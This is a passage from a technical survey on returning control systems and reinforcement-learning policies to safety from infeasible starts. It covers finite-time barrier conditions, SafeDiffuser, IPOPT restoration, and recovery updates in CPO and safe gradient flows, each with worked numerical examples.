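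*Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) compares two barrier conditions in a simulation of six wheeled robots that had to reach assigned places without colliding. With the ordinary condition, the robots had not entered the target set after 20 seconds. With a condition that tightened over time, they met deadlines of 20 and 17 seconds.

### Three conditions that guarantee a crossing

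Researchers have repaired the condition in several ways. To compare them, suppose that $h(0)=-2$, that $h$ must reach zero within 4 seconds, and that no action can raise $h$ by more than 1 per second.

**A power law.** The first repair replaces the fading pull with one that stays stronger near the boundary. While $h$ is negative, it requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge p\,|h|^q,\qquad p>0,\quad 0<q<1.$$

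At $h=-0.01$, for example, $|h|^{1/2}$ is 0.1, ten times as large as $|h|$ itself. With $w=|h|$ again, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}w^{1-q}=(1-q)\,w^{-q}\,\frac{dw}{dt}\le-p(1-q).$$

The quantity $w^{1-q}$ thus falls at least at a constant rate, and it hits zero no later than

$$T=\frac{|h(0)|^{1-q}}{p(1-q)}.$$

In the example, $q=0.5$ and $p=0.707$ give $T=4$ seconds. At the start, the condition requires the barrier function to rise by 1 per second, which is the most the actions can achieve.

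The drawback is that the system may chatter, or hop back and forth across the boundary. The slope of $|h|^q$ becomes infinite at $h=0$, so a tiny change in $h$ near the boundary causes a disproportionately large change in the required action. A computer that updates the action at fixed intervals can't adjust it fast enough.

**A margin.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, keep the exponential approach but aim it at a level $r>0$ inside the safe set. A system on its way to $r$ has to pass zero first. The condition is

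$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge k(r-h),$$

and by the same argument as before, $r-h(t)\le(r-h(0))e^{-kt}$. At the deadline $t_f$, this ensures $h(t_f)\ge0$ if

$$r\ge(r-h(0))\,e^{-kt_f}.$$

Solving for the margin gives $r\ge|h(0)|/(e^{kt_f}-1)$. With $k=0.5$, the margin must be at least 0.313, and the condition initially requires $h$ to rise at $0.5\times2.313\approx1.16$ per second, which is impossible. With $k=0.25$, the margin must be at least 1.164, and the initial required rate is $0.25\times3.164\approx0.79$ per second, which is possible. The required rate changes smoothly as $h$ crosses zero, so chattering does not occur.

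Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to enter a circle within 6 seconds while avoiding four round obstacles, which acted as the hard limit. The robot succeeded from ten random starting points and stayed within its control limits. In a separate run with one obstacle, they compared the method with a power-law controller, which moved toward the obstacle later, had too little time left to steer around it, and hit it after about 5 seconds. This shows that a condition for recovery can interfere with the hard limit, though one run isn't enough to conclude that power laws generally do worse. Li and colleagues leave handling that conflict in general to future work.

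**An exact time.** Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, let the designer draw the whole path of $h$ in advance. The designer picks a rising curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $h(0)$ and reaches zero at the chosen time, and the controller must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge\frac{d\gamma}{dt}-\alpha(h-\gamma).$$

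Since $h$ and $\gamma$ start equal, this keeps $h$ at or above the curve, so $h$ reaches zero no later than the chosen time. If the controller satisfies the condition with equality throughout, $h$ follows the curve and reaches zero at exactly that time. In the example, a straight line requires $h$ to rise at a constant rate of only 0.5 per second. The power law is the special case in which the curve rises at the rate $p|\gamma|^q$.

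| Condition | First required rise per second | Guarantee at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $k=0.5$ | 1.00 | $h\ge-0.27$ |
| Power law, $q=0.5$, $p=0.707$ | 1.00 | $h\ge0$ |
| Margin, $k=0.5$, $r=0.313$ | 1.16 | none, since no action is strong enough |
| Margin, $k=0.25$, $r=1.164$ | 0.79 | $h\ge0$ |
| Exact time, straight line | 0.50 | $h=0$ |

Chen and colleagues tried the exact-time method on a car driving at 20 m/s, 20 meters behind a slower one. The required gap was 1.8 seconds, or 36 meters at that speed, so $h$ started at −16, and the car had 15 seconds to restore the gap. They chose the curve that minimized control effort, the sum of the squared accelerations. The car recovered at 15 seconds, with about 25% less effort than under a power law and about 65% less than under a third method with a fixed time limit, though both of those methods restored the gap sooner.

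Chen and colleagues treat that earlier recovery as needlessly aggressive, but whether it is depends on what happens in the meantime. If the lead car might brake at any moment, every second at too short a distance carries a risk, so recovering early is worth some effort. Waiting does less harm in their second test, where cars enter a roundabout at random and may be too close to a car they will have to merge with. The gap matters mainly when that other car is due at the merging point, which is also the deadline for recovery.

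The measure in that test was the number of time steps in which every merging order had a conflict. In balanced traffic, cars averaged 0.54 such steps without any recovery method, 0.23 with a power law and 0.16 with exact-time recovery. In heavy traffic, the power law and exact-time recovery both averaged 0.21. The method with a fixed time limit did worse than both, averaging 0.52 in balanced traffic and 0.45 in heavy traffic, so the benefit depended on the recovery condition.

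### Limits on control strength

In the example, full effort would raise $h$ from −2 to zero in 2 seconds, half the time allowed. But the margin condition with $k=0.5$ fails because it requires $h$ to rise fastest at the start. Any $k$ up to about 0.398 would work. A failed certificate therefore shows only that the available actions cannot meet the designer's chosen condition at the chosen settings, and recovery may still be possible.

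Lowering $k$ reduces the rise required at the start but needs a larger margin, and the safe set may not have room for it. Suppose $h$ is a distance in meters and the safe set is a strip 2 meters wide between two walls, so $h$ is at most 1 in the strip. With $k=0.25$, the margin is 1.164, so the condition must eventually fail if it stays in force after the crossing. With $k=0.3$, the margin is 0.86 and the first required rise is 0.86 meters per second, so both limits hold.

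The strength of the actions usually also varies from state to state. Li and colleagues therefore compare the strongest requirement with the weakest available action across all states where $h$ is between its starting value and zero. If that action meets that requirement, the controller can satisfy the condition throughout this range. In simple cases, checking the starting state is enough because the requirement is strongest there.

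Gadginmath and colleagues turn this comparison into a recovery time. They define the barrier authority $\sigma(x)$ as the fastest rise in $h$ that any permitted action can produce at state $x$. Instead of $h\ge0$, their controller enforces $h+r(t)\ge0$, where $r(t)$ now stands for an allowance that starts at the size of the violation and shrinks to zero at the deadline. If the allowance shrinks at a constant rate, the shortest deadline that their condition can certify is

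$$T_{\min}=\frac{|h(0)|}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest authority anywhere in the region that the allowance permits. In the running example this gives $2/1=2$ seconds, the true minimum.

$T_{\min}$ can also be much longer than recovery requires. Gadginmath and colleagues simulate a car driving at 24 m/s, 30 meters behind another driving at 20 m/s. The required gap is 1.8 seconds, so $h(0)=-13.2$. The smallest authority is 0.70 per second, which makes $T_{\min}$ 18.79 seconds, and in their simulations the condition became unsatisfiable for any shorter deadline. Yet with the same equations and force limit, full braking restores the gap in about 3 seconds.

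The authority is low only at first. At 24 m/s the car is still gaining on the one in front, which cancels most of the benefit of braking. By the time the two speeds match, the authority is about 4.6 per second. An allowance that shrank slowly at first and faster later could therefore meet a much shorter deadline, and Gadginmath and colleagues note that a designer may choose one. The 18.79-second limit is due mainly to the constant schedule rather than the car.

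Some recoveries, such as that of the car 4 meters from the wall and closing at 6 m/s, can't satisfy any condition that requires $h$ to rise from the first moment. A method from Ames and colleagues gives a suitable $h$ for this case. It fixes a maneuver, here full braking, and sets $h$ to the lowest safety margin the system would reach if it started the maneuver now. While the car is closing on the wall, this gives $h=d-5-v^2/12$, so a car in the set where $h\ge0$ can stay there.

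The car starts at $h=-4$, and even full braking only holds $h$ at $-4$ until the car stops one second later. It can then reverse, passing the 5-meter line about 1.2 seconds later. The power law, the margin method and the exact-time method would all reject this start, because each requires $h$ to rise immediately.

van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, use a test that permits such detours. They pick a backup controller and a time $T$ and compute the value of $h$ that the system would have after $T$ seconds under the backup. If that value is at least zero, the system can return in time, whatever $h$ does on the way. With "brake, then reverse" as the backup and $T=3$ seconds, the car at 4 meters passes.

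The method is designed for systems that start inside a set and may leave it for a while, such as a drone that has to come within sight of a beacon at regular intervals. To use it for recovery from an unsafe start, someone must supply a working backup controller. The designer must also check the hard limit separately, because the test covers only where the system ends up under that controller.

Gadginmath and colleagues warn that a controller can satisfy the barrier condition now and still steer the system to a state where no permitted action satisfies it. Ruling this out requires checking all future states, which brings back part of the computation that barrier functions were meant to avoid.

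### Recovery with partly unknown dynamics

The conditions so far require a known model of how the system responds to control inputs. After a fault or a sudden change, such a model is often unavailable. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (Dorsey, Garg and Goel, 2026) addresses systems with a known form but an unknown constant parameter $\theta$. The controller must bring the system into the safe set, keep it there and steer it to a goal point.

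While the system recovers, the controller compares its predictions with the observed motion and adjusts an estimate of $\theta$. It also maintains an upper bound on the error of the estimate. The bound starts at a known value and never grows. The controller then enforces the power law with the estimate in place of the true $\theta$, plus a safety margin equal to the error bound times the sensitivity of $dh/dt$ to $\theta$. This margin covers the largest error still possible, so the true $h$ obeys the power law too. The guaranteed recovery time is therefore the same as if $\theta$ were known, but the controller needs stronger actions to achieve it.

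The test used a small unstable system with a true parameter of 2, initially estimated as 0. The system started outside the safe set at $h=-1.35$, and the power law guaranteed recovery within 2.324 seconds. Three controllers ran for five seconds each.

| Controller | Entered the safe set after | $h$ after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true parameter | 0.636 s | 1.20 |
| Learns the parameter, with a safety margin | 0.528 s | 1.18 |
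| Assumes 0 throughout, no margin | 0.707 s, then left again | −5.32 |

The learning controller recovered even sooner than the one given the parameter, probably because its safety margin was largest at the start and made it correct more strongly. The naive controller also entered the safe set well within 2.324 seconds. A test stopped at that moment would have recorded a success, but by the end the controller's violation was about four times as large as at the beginning. In a second test that started inside the safe set, the naive controller left after 4.54 seconds, while the other two stayed inside.

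The evidence comes from one constructed system. The naive controller lacked both the learning and the margin, so the test can't separate their contributions. The theorem assumes the quadratic program always has a solution. Dorsey and colleagues don't guarantee this, and the large initial margin makes the program's constraints harder to satisfy when actions are limited. The controller also needs a correct bound on its initial error, and in the test that bound exactly equaled the true error.

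### Diffusion models, which start from noise

The state in a barrier condition need not be physical. Researchers have applied the same inequality to a policy's parameters, to the text a language model is generating, and to a plan a computer is still drafting. An unsafe start is normal for such a plan.

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples. It produces something new, such as an image, by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time over many steps. Robotics researchers use these models to plan, turning a random scatter of points into a path from the robot's position to its goal. At the start, some of the points will almost certainly lie inside walls or obstacles.

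*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. After the model generates the next version of the path, a quadratic program finds the nearest version in which every point satisfies the control barrier condition. Time in this condition is denoising progress, and the path only has to be safe when denoising ends.

This setting avoids two difficulties that cars and robots face. A draft path can run through a wall without harming anyone, so no hard limit applies during recovery. A computer can also move a point on a draft any distance in one step, so the strength of the actions is unlimited.

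Once a point lies outside the obstacles, the barrier condition never lets it pass through one again, so it may get stuck on the wrong side. Xiao and colleagues offer two variants to prevent this. One loosens the condition at first and gradually tightens it. The other replaces $h\ge0$ with a lower bound on $h$ that starts below the value of $h$ at the noise and rises to zero. Gadginmath and colleagues later used a similar shrinking allowance in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026).

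In a maze with two forbidden regions, the unmodified planner violated both constraints, with safety values of −0.98 and −0.89. Cutting off the unsafe part of the path satisfied the simpler constraint but left the complex one at −0.76. Guiding the denoising with gradients, a common method without a guarantee, violated both. SafeDiffuser raised the values to about −0.0000002 and −0.0000005. Xiao and colleagues suggest computation error as one reason they are not exactly zero, which is consistent with their size, two and four times the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1.

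The table below compares the unmodified planner with the basic version of SafeDiffuser. The score measures task success, and for the robot arm it is a reward.

| Task | Score, unmodified | Score, SafeDiffuser | Seconds per step, unmodified | Seconds per step, SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.007 | 0.106 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.037 | 0.183 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.170 |
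| Robot arm | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.038 | 0.088 |

Performance fell somewhat with the safety constraints in three of the four tasks, though the maze scores varied so much between runs that how much it fell there is uncertain. The arm did better with the constraints, perhaps because staying within its joint limits kept it from colliding with itself. The computing time per step rose by a factor of two to fifteen.

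The 2023 method shares a weakness with the ordinary control barrier condition, because a linear $\alpha$ pulls a point that starts in violation toward the boundary but doesn't guarantee that it crosses. Li and colleagues credit the later version, *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as the source of their margin method, which they extended to physical systems with limited actions. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also adds constraints to trained diffusion planners without retraining them, but it constrains the distribution of plans.

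SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers only the points on the finished plan, and it requires someone to write the constraints as differentiable functions. The robot still has to follow the plan. If it slips or drifts, it can end up in an unsafe state even though the plan is safe, and the limits on its actions then apply again.

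## Moving a policy's parameters back within the constraints

Choosing actions with barrier conditions brings a system's state back to safety. If the policy is infeasible, its parameters have to change too, or the system will keep returning to unsafe states. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $f(\theta)$ the negative of the expected reward, so that lower is better, and $g(\theta)$ the expected cost minus its limit. The policy is feasible when $g(\theta)\le 0$, and a positive $g(\theta)$ is the size of the violation.

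Unlike a moving car's speed, a policy's parameters can change by any amount in one update, and the policies between the old parameters and the new ones harm nobody unless someone runs them. But the learner has limited information about which change to make. By running the current policy for some episodes, it can estimate $g$ and its gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the fastest rise. It can infer little from these estimates about parameters far away, so most methods move in small steps and measure again.

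### Feasibility restoration in numerical optimization

Numerical optimizers have long dealt with infeasible starting points, though usually in problems where a computer can calculate $f$ and $g$ exactly. One common approach is Roger Fletcher and Sven Leyffer's filter method, which keeps a list, called the filter, of the violation and objective value of earlier points. The optimizer accepts a new point if, compared with each pair on the list, it has a lower violation or a lower objective. Suppose the list holds a violation of 0.4 with an objective of 5, and a violation of 0.1 with an objective of 8. A point with violation 0.3 and objective 7 passes because its violation is lower than the first pair's and its objective is lower than the second's. A point with violation 0.3 and objective 9 fails because the second pair is lower on both.

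Sometimes every step the optimizer tries fails this test, however short. IPOPT, a widely used open-source optimizer by Andreas Wächter and Lorenz Biegler, then starts a restoration phase. It sets the original objective aside and, in effect, minimizes

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,g_i(\theta))+\frac{\zeta}{2}\,\|D(\theta-\theta_R)\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta_R$ is the point at which the phase began, $D$ rescales the variables and $\zeta$ is a small weight. The sum is the total violation. The second term discourages the optimizer from wandering further than it needs to, since the objective may be much worse far away.

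The restoration phase ends when the optimizer finds a point that the filter accepts and whose constraint violation is, by default, at most 90% of that at $\theta_R$. That point may still be infeasible. IPOPT then returns to working on both the objective and the constraints, and can start another restoration phase if it gets stuck again.

Restoration can also fail by reaching an infeasible stationary point, where no small change reduces the violation to first order. IPOPT then stops and reports that it has converged to a point of local infeasibility, though a feasible point may still exist elsewhere.

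### Recovery steps in reinforcement learning

The oldest way to correct an infeasible policy in reinforcement learning is to penalize it for the violation. A primal-dual method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The weight, called a multiplier, rises while the policy is over its cost limit and falls while it is under. Such a method can start from any policy, but the multiplier takes time to build up. Suppose the violation stays at 0.4 and the multiplier starts at zero and grows by a tenth of the violation, or 0.04, per update. If the multiplier must reach 2 before the cost outweighs the reward, the learner will put reward ahead of safety for 50 updates.

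Starting with a high multiplier avoids the delay, but the policy can lose a lot of reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, saw this when they tried an initial value of 1,000 on two simulated tasks, although the policies did satisfy the constraint. A fixed penalty was also hard to set. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to large constraint violations, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

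Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recomputes the balance at every update. It approximates the reward and the cost by straight lines around the current parameters $\theta_k$ and looks for the update that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the straight lines are reliable only nearby. The permitted neighborhood, called the trust region, is

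$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta ,$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions.

Approximation errors can leave the policy over its limit. If the violation is small, the ordinary update corrects it and may still gain reward. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for one update and takes the recovery step

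$$\theta^{*}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b ,$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the cost. This is the point in the trust region with the lowest predicted cost. A line search then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

Under the linear approximation, an update within the trust region can reduce the cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$, so recovery begins when the violation exceeds this amount. For example, if a policy has one parameter, $H=1$, $\delta=0.02$ and a cost gradient of 2, each update can move the parameter by up to 0.2, which lowers the cost by up to 0.4. Two recovery steps then reduce a violation of 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.2. The ordinary update can correct the remaining 0.2, so it resumes.

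CPO's theory follows the safe-start tradition: the exact update always has a solution if the first policy is feasible, and the recovery step only corrects errors in the practical version. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the violation after an ordinary update, but it is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta=0.01$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage, a measure of how much the new policy's choice in a single state can change the expected future cost. The recovery step has no such bound. CPO kept the cost near its limit in their experiments, but these compare whole algorithms and don't show how much the recovery step contributed.

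Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, changed both the direction of the recovery update and when it ends. CPO's step reduces the cost without regard to the reward. Their method first looks for updates that would bring the cost within the limit without lowering the predicted reward, and picks the one with the lowest cost. If there are none, it picks the update that reaches the limit with the smallest loss of reward. Protecting the reward can make the cost fall by much less. If the directions of falling cost and rising reward are 150 degrees apart, the best update that loses no reward reduces the cost by only half as much as a pure recovery step of the same size.

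The other change addresses policies that hover around the cost limit and keep switching between recovery and ordinary updates. Xuan and colleagues continue the recovery until the cost falls below a second, lower threshold, which gives the ordinary updates some room before the cost reaches the limit again.

Xuan and colleagues' method met the constraint in all five simulated tasks, while CPO broke it in four. When they removed the recovery update in one task, the reward rose, but the cost reached 15, well over the limit. This is good evidence that the recovery update matters in that task, but the test removed the whole update, so it doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of protecting the reward. They have no proof that the method converges.

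Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply recovery to a stricter kind of constraint. Instead of limiting the average cost, they require that the cost of an episode exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean cost $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and the requirement holds if

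$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2\quad\text{and}\quad \mu\le\ell .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

The algorithm chooses among three kinds of update, in order of priority. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean cost within the limit, it minimizes the mean cost. If the mean can be kept within the limit but the Cantelli condition can't be met, it reduces the violation of that condition while keeping the mean down. It tries to increase reward only if both conditions can be met.

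The order matters because squaring $\ell-\mu$ removes its sign. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a policy with a mean cost of 170 satisfies the Cantelli inequality as well as one with a mean cost of 30. If the mean were above 100, an algorithm trying to satisfy the inequality could do so by raising the mean further.

Tangri and Calliess state that no tier guarantees the constraint. In three simulated tasks with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 30 runs each, 100%, 87% and 87% of runs settled within the 2% limit, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% for a version of CPO. The policies earned less reward, for example 81 instead of 203 in a task with a battery-limited robot. In two of the tasks, every run ended with the Cantelli condition still violated, although the true probability of violating the constraint was usually below 2%. Because the condition is stricter than the real constraint, a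 policy can meet the constraint without recovering far enough to satisfy the condition.

### A policy that gets stuck

All these recovery steps follow the local slope of the cost, and the slope can lead to a dead end. Consider a policy with a single parameter and the constraint function

$$g(\theta)=(\theta^2-1)^2+0.5\,\theta .$$

The policy is feasible for $\theta$ between about −1.35 and −0.65. At $\theta=-1$, for example, $g=-0.5$. Suppose training starts at $\theta=2$, where the violation is 10.

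The slope is $g'(\theta)=4\theta^3-4\theta+0.5$, which is 24.5 at the start. Small downhill steps reduce the violation quickly at first, to 0.5 at $\theta=1$. The steps then shrink and stop near $\theta=0.93$, an infeasible stationary point where the slope is zero but the violation is still 0.48. The feasible policies lie on the far side of a ridge, which peaks near $\theta=0.13$ with a violation of 1.03. Any continuous path from 0.93 to the feasible region must cross that ridge, so the violation must more than double before it can fall to zero.

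If the operator also sets a hard limit of 0.8 on the violation, no continuous path is permitted. In viability theory, the policy at 0.93 is then outside the capture basin for gradual changes. It could still jump over the ridge, since the policies there need never run, but the slope at 0.93 can't be used to determine where to land.

Large steps sometimes succeed by luck. If each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed step size, the first step from $\theta=2$ has the following results.

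| Step size | First landing point | Violation there | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.78 | settles near 0.93 |
| 0.12 | −0.94 | none | already feasible |
| 0.20 | −2.90 | 53 | far worse than the start |

The trust region sets the length of CPO's recovery step, so the step doesn't shrink with the slope. With $H=1$ and $\delta=0.02$, the proposed step is 0.2 downhill. From $\theta=1$ this leads to 0.8, where the violation is slightly higher, and the next step would lead back. The line search can shorten the steps, but then the policy settles at 0.93 as before. A step long enough to clear the ridge from there would need a trust region about 16 times as large. It would also need a direction, which the recovery formula can't provide at the stuck point because the slope there is zero and the formula divides by zero.

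Restarting is a common remedy in numerical optimization. From any starting point left of 0.127, small downhill steps reach a feasible policy. But randomly restarting a trained policy discards everything it has learned, and the operator has to run more infeasible policies to retrain it.

### Constraints on the velocity of the parameters

Restoration and recovery steps alternate between improving the objective and reducing constraint violations. A safe gradient flow does both at once by limiting how fast and in which direction the parameters may move. *On Constraints in First-Order Optimization* (Muehlebach and Jordan, 2021) derives such a limit from mechanics, where a wall restricts a ball's velocity only while the ball touches it.

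Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters with velocity $-\nabla f(\theta)$, the direction that improves the objective fastest. While the policy is feasible and away from the boundary, Muehlebach and Jordan leave this velocity alone. On the boundary, where $g(\theta)=0$, the velocity $v$ must not increase $g$, which means $\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}v\le0$. They extend the condition to infeasible parameters by requiring the violation to shrink at a rate proportional to its size:

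$$\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}v\le-\alpha\,g(\theta),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

Many velocities may satisfy this. The flow picks the one closest to ordinary gradient descent by solving the quadratic program

$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v+\nabla f(\theta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla g_i(\theta)^{\top}v\le-\alpha\,g_i(\theta)$$

for every constraint $i$ that the parameters currently violate or just meet. Even when the feasible region has a complicated curved shape, the conditions on $v$ are straight lines or planes.

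With a single constraint, the solution has a simple formula. The velocity is

$$v=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\alpha g-\nabla g^{\top}\nabla f}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

If gradient descent already reduces the violation fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the flow leaves the descent direction unchanged. Otherwise, the flow adds just enough of the direction that lowers $g$ to reduce the violation at the required rate.

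Along the flow, $dg/dt=\nabla g^{\top}v\le-\alpha g$. This is the ordinary control barrier condition with $h=-g$ and the parameters in place of the state, so the violation again decays exponentially, with no guarantee that it reaches zero:

$$g(\theta(t))\le g(\theta(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

A large $\alpha$ puts more weight on returning to the feasible set, and a small one on improving the objective.

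A computer has to update the parameters in separate steps. If each step has size $\eta$ and $g$ is nearly linear over that step, an update removes at least a fraction $\alpha\eta$ of the violation. With $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the fraction is 10%. A policy that starts with a violation of 0.4 has at most $0.4\times0.9^{28}=0.0209$ left after 28 updates and 0.0188 after 29, so it needs at most 29 updates to get below 0.02.

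To ensure that the policy becomes feasible, the designer can aim at a stricter limit, as in the margin method for barrier functions. If the designer tightens the limit by 0.02, the violation of the stricter limit starts at 0.42. It falls below 0.02 within 29 updates, at which point the policy satisfies the original limit. If each update takes 100 episodes, the policy may be infeasible for as many as 2,900 episodes, which may do harm.

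Muehlebach and Jordan prove that the continuous flow approaches the feasible set from any starting point and ends at stationary points of the constrained problem, as long as a trajectory exists. The result holds even when the objective and constraints have complicated shapes. Their convergence theorem for the discrete-step version requires a convex problem, meaning a bowl-shaped objective and a feasible region without dents. The expected reward and cost of a neural network policy rarely meet this requirement.

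Both results also need a condition at every point, feasible or not. There must be some direction that reduces all the violated constraints at once. The example with the ridge breaks this condition. At $\theta=0.93$, the gradient is zero and the violation is 0.48, so the quadratic program requires

$$0\cdot v\le-0.48\,\alpha .$$

No velocity satisfies this, so the program has no solution.

Suppose the objective is flat and $\alpha=1$. To keep the violation falling on schedule, the parameter must move at speed $g/g'$, which grows as the policy approaches the stuck point near $\theta=0.93$. The required speed is 0.41 at $\theta=2$, 1 at $\theta=1$, 3.7 at $\theta=0.95$ and 16 at $\theta=0.935$. The violation follows $10e^{-t}$ exactly until it reaches 0.48 after about 3.03 units of time, when the required speed becomes infinite and the flow breaks down. Small downhill steps slow to a halt at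 the same place. Starting between the ridge and the stuck point doesn't help either, because the condition then forces the parameter to the right, toward the stuck point.

### Returning to safety in one update

A learner also has to cope with errors in its estimates. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, add a term to the velocity condition to absorb them. Their update is $\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\xi$, where $\xi$ solves

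$$\min_\xi\ \tfrac12\|\xi+\nabla f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha g_j+\nabla g_j^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0$$

for every constraint $j$, with $\beta>0$. With $\beta=0$, this is the safe gradient flow again. The extra term makes larger updates meet a stricter condition, because they rely more heavily on the estimated gradient and on the assumption that the cost changes in a straight line.

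A short calculation shows what the term achieves. Suppose the gradient of $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then an update can raise $g$ above its straight-line prediction by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2\|\xi\|^2$. Combining this with the condition on $\xi$ gives

$$g(\theta_{\text{new}})\le(1-\alpha\eta)\,g(\theta)-\frac{\eta}{2}(\beta-L\eta)\|\xi\|^2 .$$

The step size must be below both $1/\alpha$ and $\beta/L$. The first term on the right is the part of the violation that the safe gradient flow would leave. The second term reduces the violation further, and if it is larger than the first, the policy becomes feasible in a single update.

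With estimates in place of exact values, some of the reduction has to cover their errors. Mestres and colleagues define the margin

$$M=\frac{\frac{\eta}{2}(\beta-L\eta)\|\xi\|^2-(1-\alpha\eta)\,\hat g(\theta)}{1+\eta\|\xi\|},$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated violation. If $M$ is positive and the errors in the estimates of $g$ and its gradient are both at most $M$, the new policy is feasible. The theorem then gives the number of episodes that makes such accuracy likely. If all $N$ episodes come from the current policy, it requires

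$$N\ge\frac{2\varphi^2}{M^2}\ln\frac{2}{\rho}\quad\text{and}\quad N\ge\frac{2d\,\psi^2}{M^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\rho}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the largest discounted cost an episode can have, $\psi$ is a similar bound for each component of the gradient, and $d$ is now the number of parameters. Under these conditions, the new policy satisfies a single constraint with probability at least $1-2\rho$, and all $q$ constraints with probability at least $1-2q\rho$. The designer chooses $\rho$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes.

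Mestres and colleagues explain that a policy can recover in one update only if the violation is "not too extreme". One reason is that, for an update of a given size, $M$ falls as the violation grows. A numerical example shows a second reason. It uses the settings from their navigation experiment, $\alpha=9$, $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. It assumes that the policy has one parameter, that $g$ has a slope of 2, that $L=4$, and that the reward is flat, so $\xi$ is the shortest update the condition allows.

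| Violation before | Length of $\xi$ | Upper bound on $g$ afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | −0.007 |
| 0.20 | 1.37 | −0.036 |
| 0.23 | no solution | none |

From 0.10, the policy may end up just short of the limit, because the violation is small and so is the update. A reward that favors the same direction would lengthen the update and move the policy across the limit. From 0.15 or 0.20, the policy is certain to cross if the estimates are exact. Above 0.222, the condition on $\xi$ has no solution, even though the cost still has a slope of 2 and an ordinary downhill step would reduce it.

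With a smaller $\alpha$, the program has a solution for larger violations. Setting $\alpha=1$ extends the range to violations up to 2, but each update is guaranteed to remove only 10% of the violation, so recovery can take up to 29 updates. Adjusting $\alpha$ during recovery could combine the wider range with faster progress. From a violation of 0.4, an update with $\alpha=4.5$ leaves at most 0.164, and one with $\alpha=9$ then makes the policy feasible, provided the slope is still 2. Mestres and colleagues leave such adaptive tuning to future work.

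The required number of episodes is a harder problem. In the third row of the table, $M$ is about 0.032. In the navigation task, an episode has 51 discounted steps with a factor of 0.98, so if each step can cost up to 1, $\varphi$ is about 32. For a 90% chance of success, the first condition alone requires roughly 7.6 million episodes. The number required by the second condition, for the gradient, also grows with the number of parameters, and the navigation policy has 800. Mestres and colleagues collected 100 episodes per update. Their bounds cover the worst possible spread of costs, and real costs usually vary much less, so the algorithm may work with far fewer episodes than the theorem requires. A successful run with 100 episodes is evidence about how the algorithm performs in practice, but it doesn't confirm the stated probability.

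Reusing old episodes can reduce the need for new ones. The learner weights each old episode by how much more or less likely its actions are under the current policy than under the policy that generated it. These weights can become very large. If every action has a probability of at least one half, the theorem's general bound for an old episode of 51 steps is $2^{51}$ times as large as for a new one. Mestres and colleagues prove a tighter bound for policies with similar parameters, which favors recent episodes. In their experiments, reusing episodes with unrestricted weights worked about as well as using only new episodes. Restricting the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 made learning clearly faster, but it biases the estimates, which the theorem assumes are unbiased.

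In the navigation task, a simulated robot had to reach a target on a floor plan without hitting obstacles it didn't know about. Over 1,500 updates and five random seeds, the new method earned more reward than CPO. The policies stayed feasible throughout or recovered from an infeasible start. The second task was to balance a pole on a cart without hitting a wall. Every method, including CPO, stayed within the constraint throughout, so the task tested whether they could preserve safety but gave no evidence about recovery.

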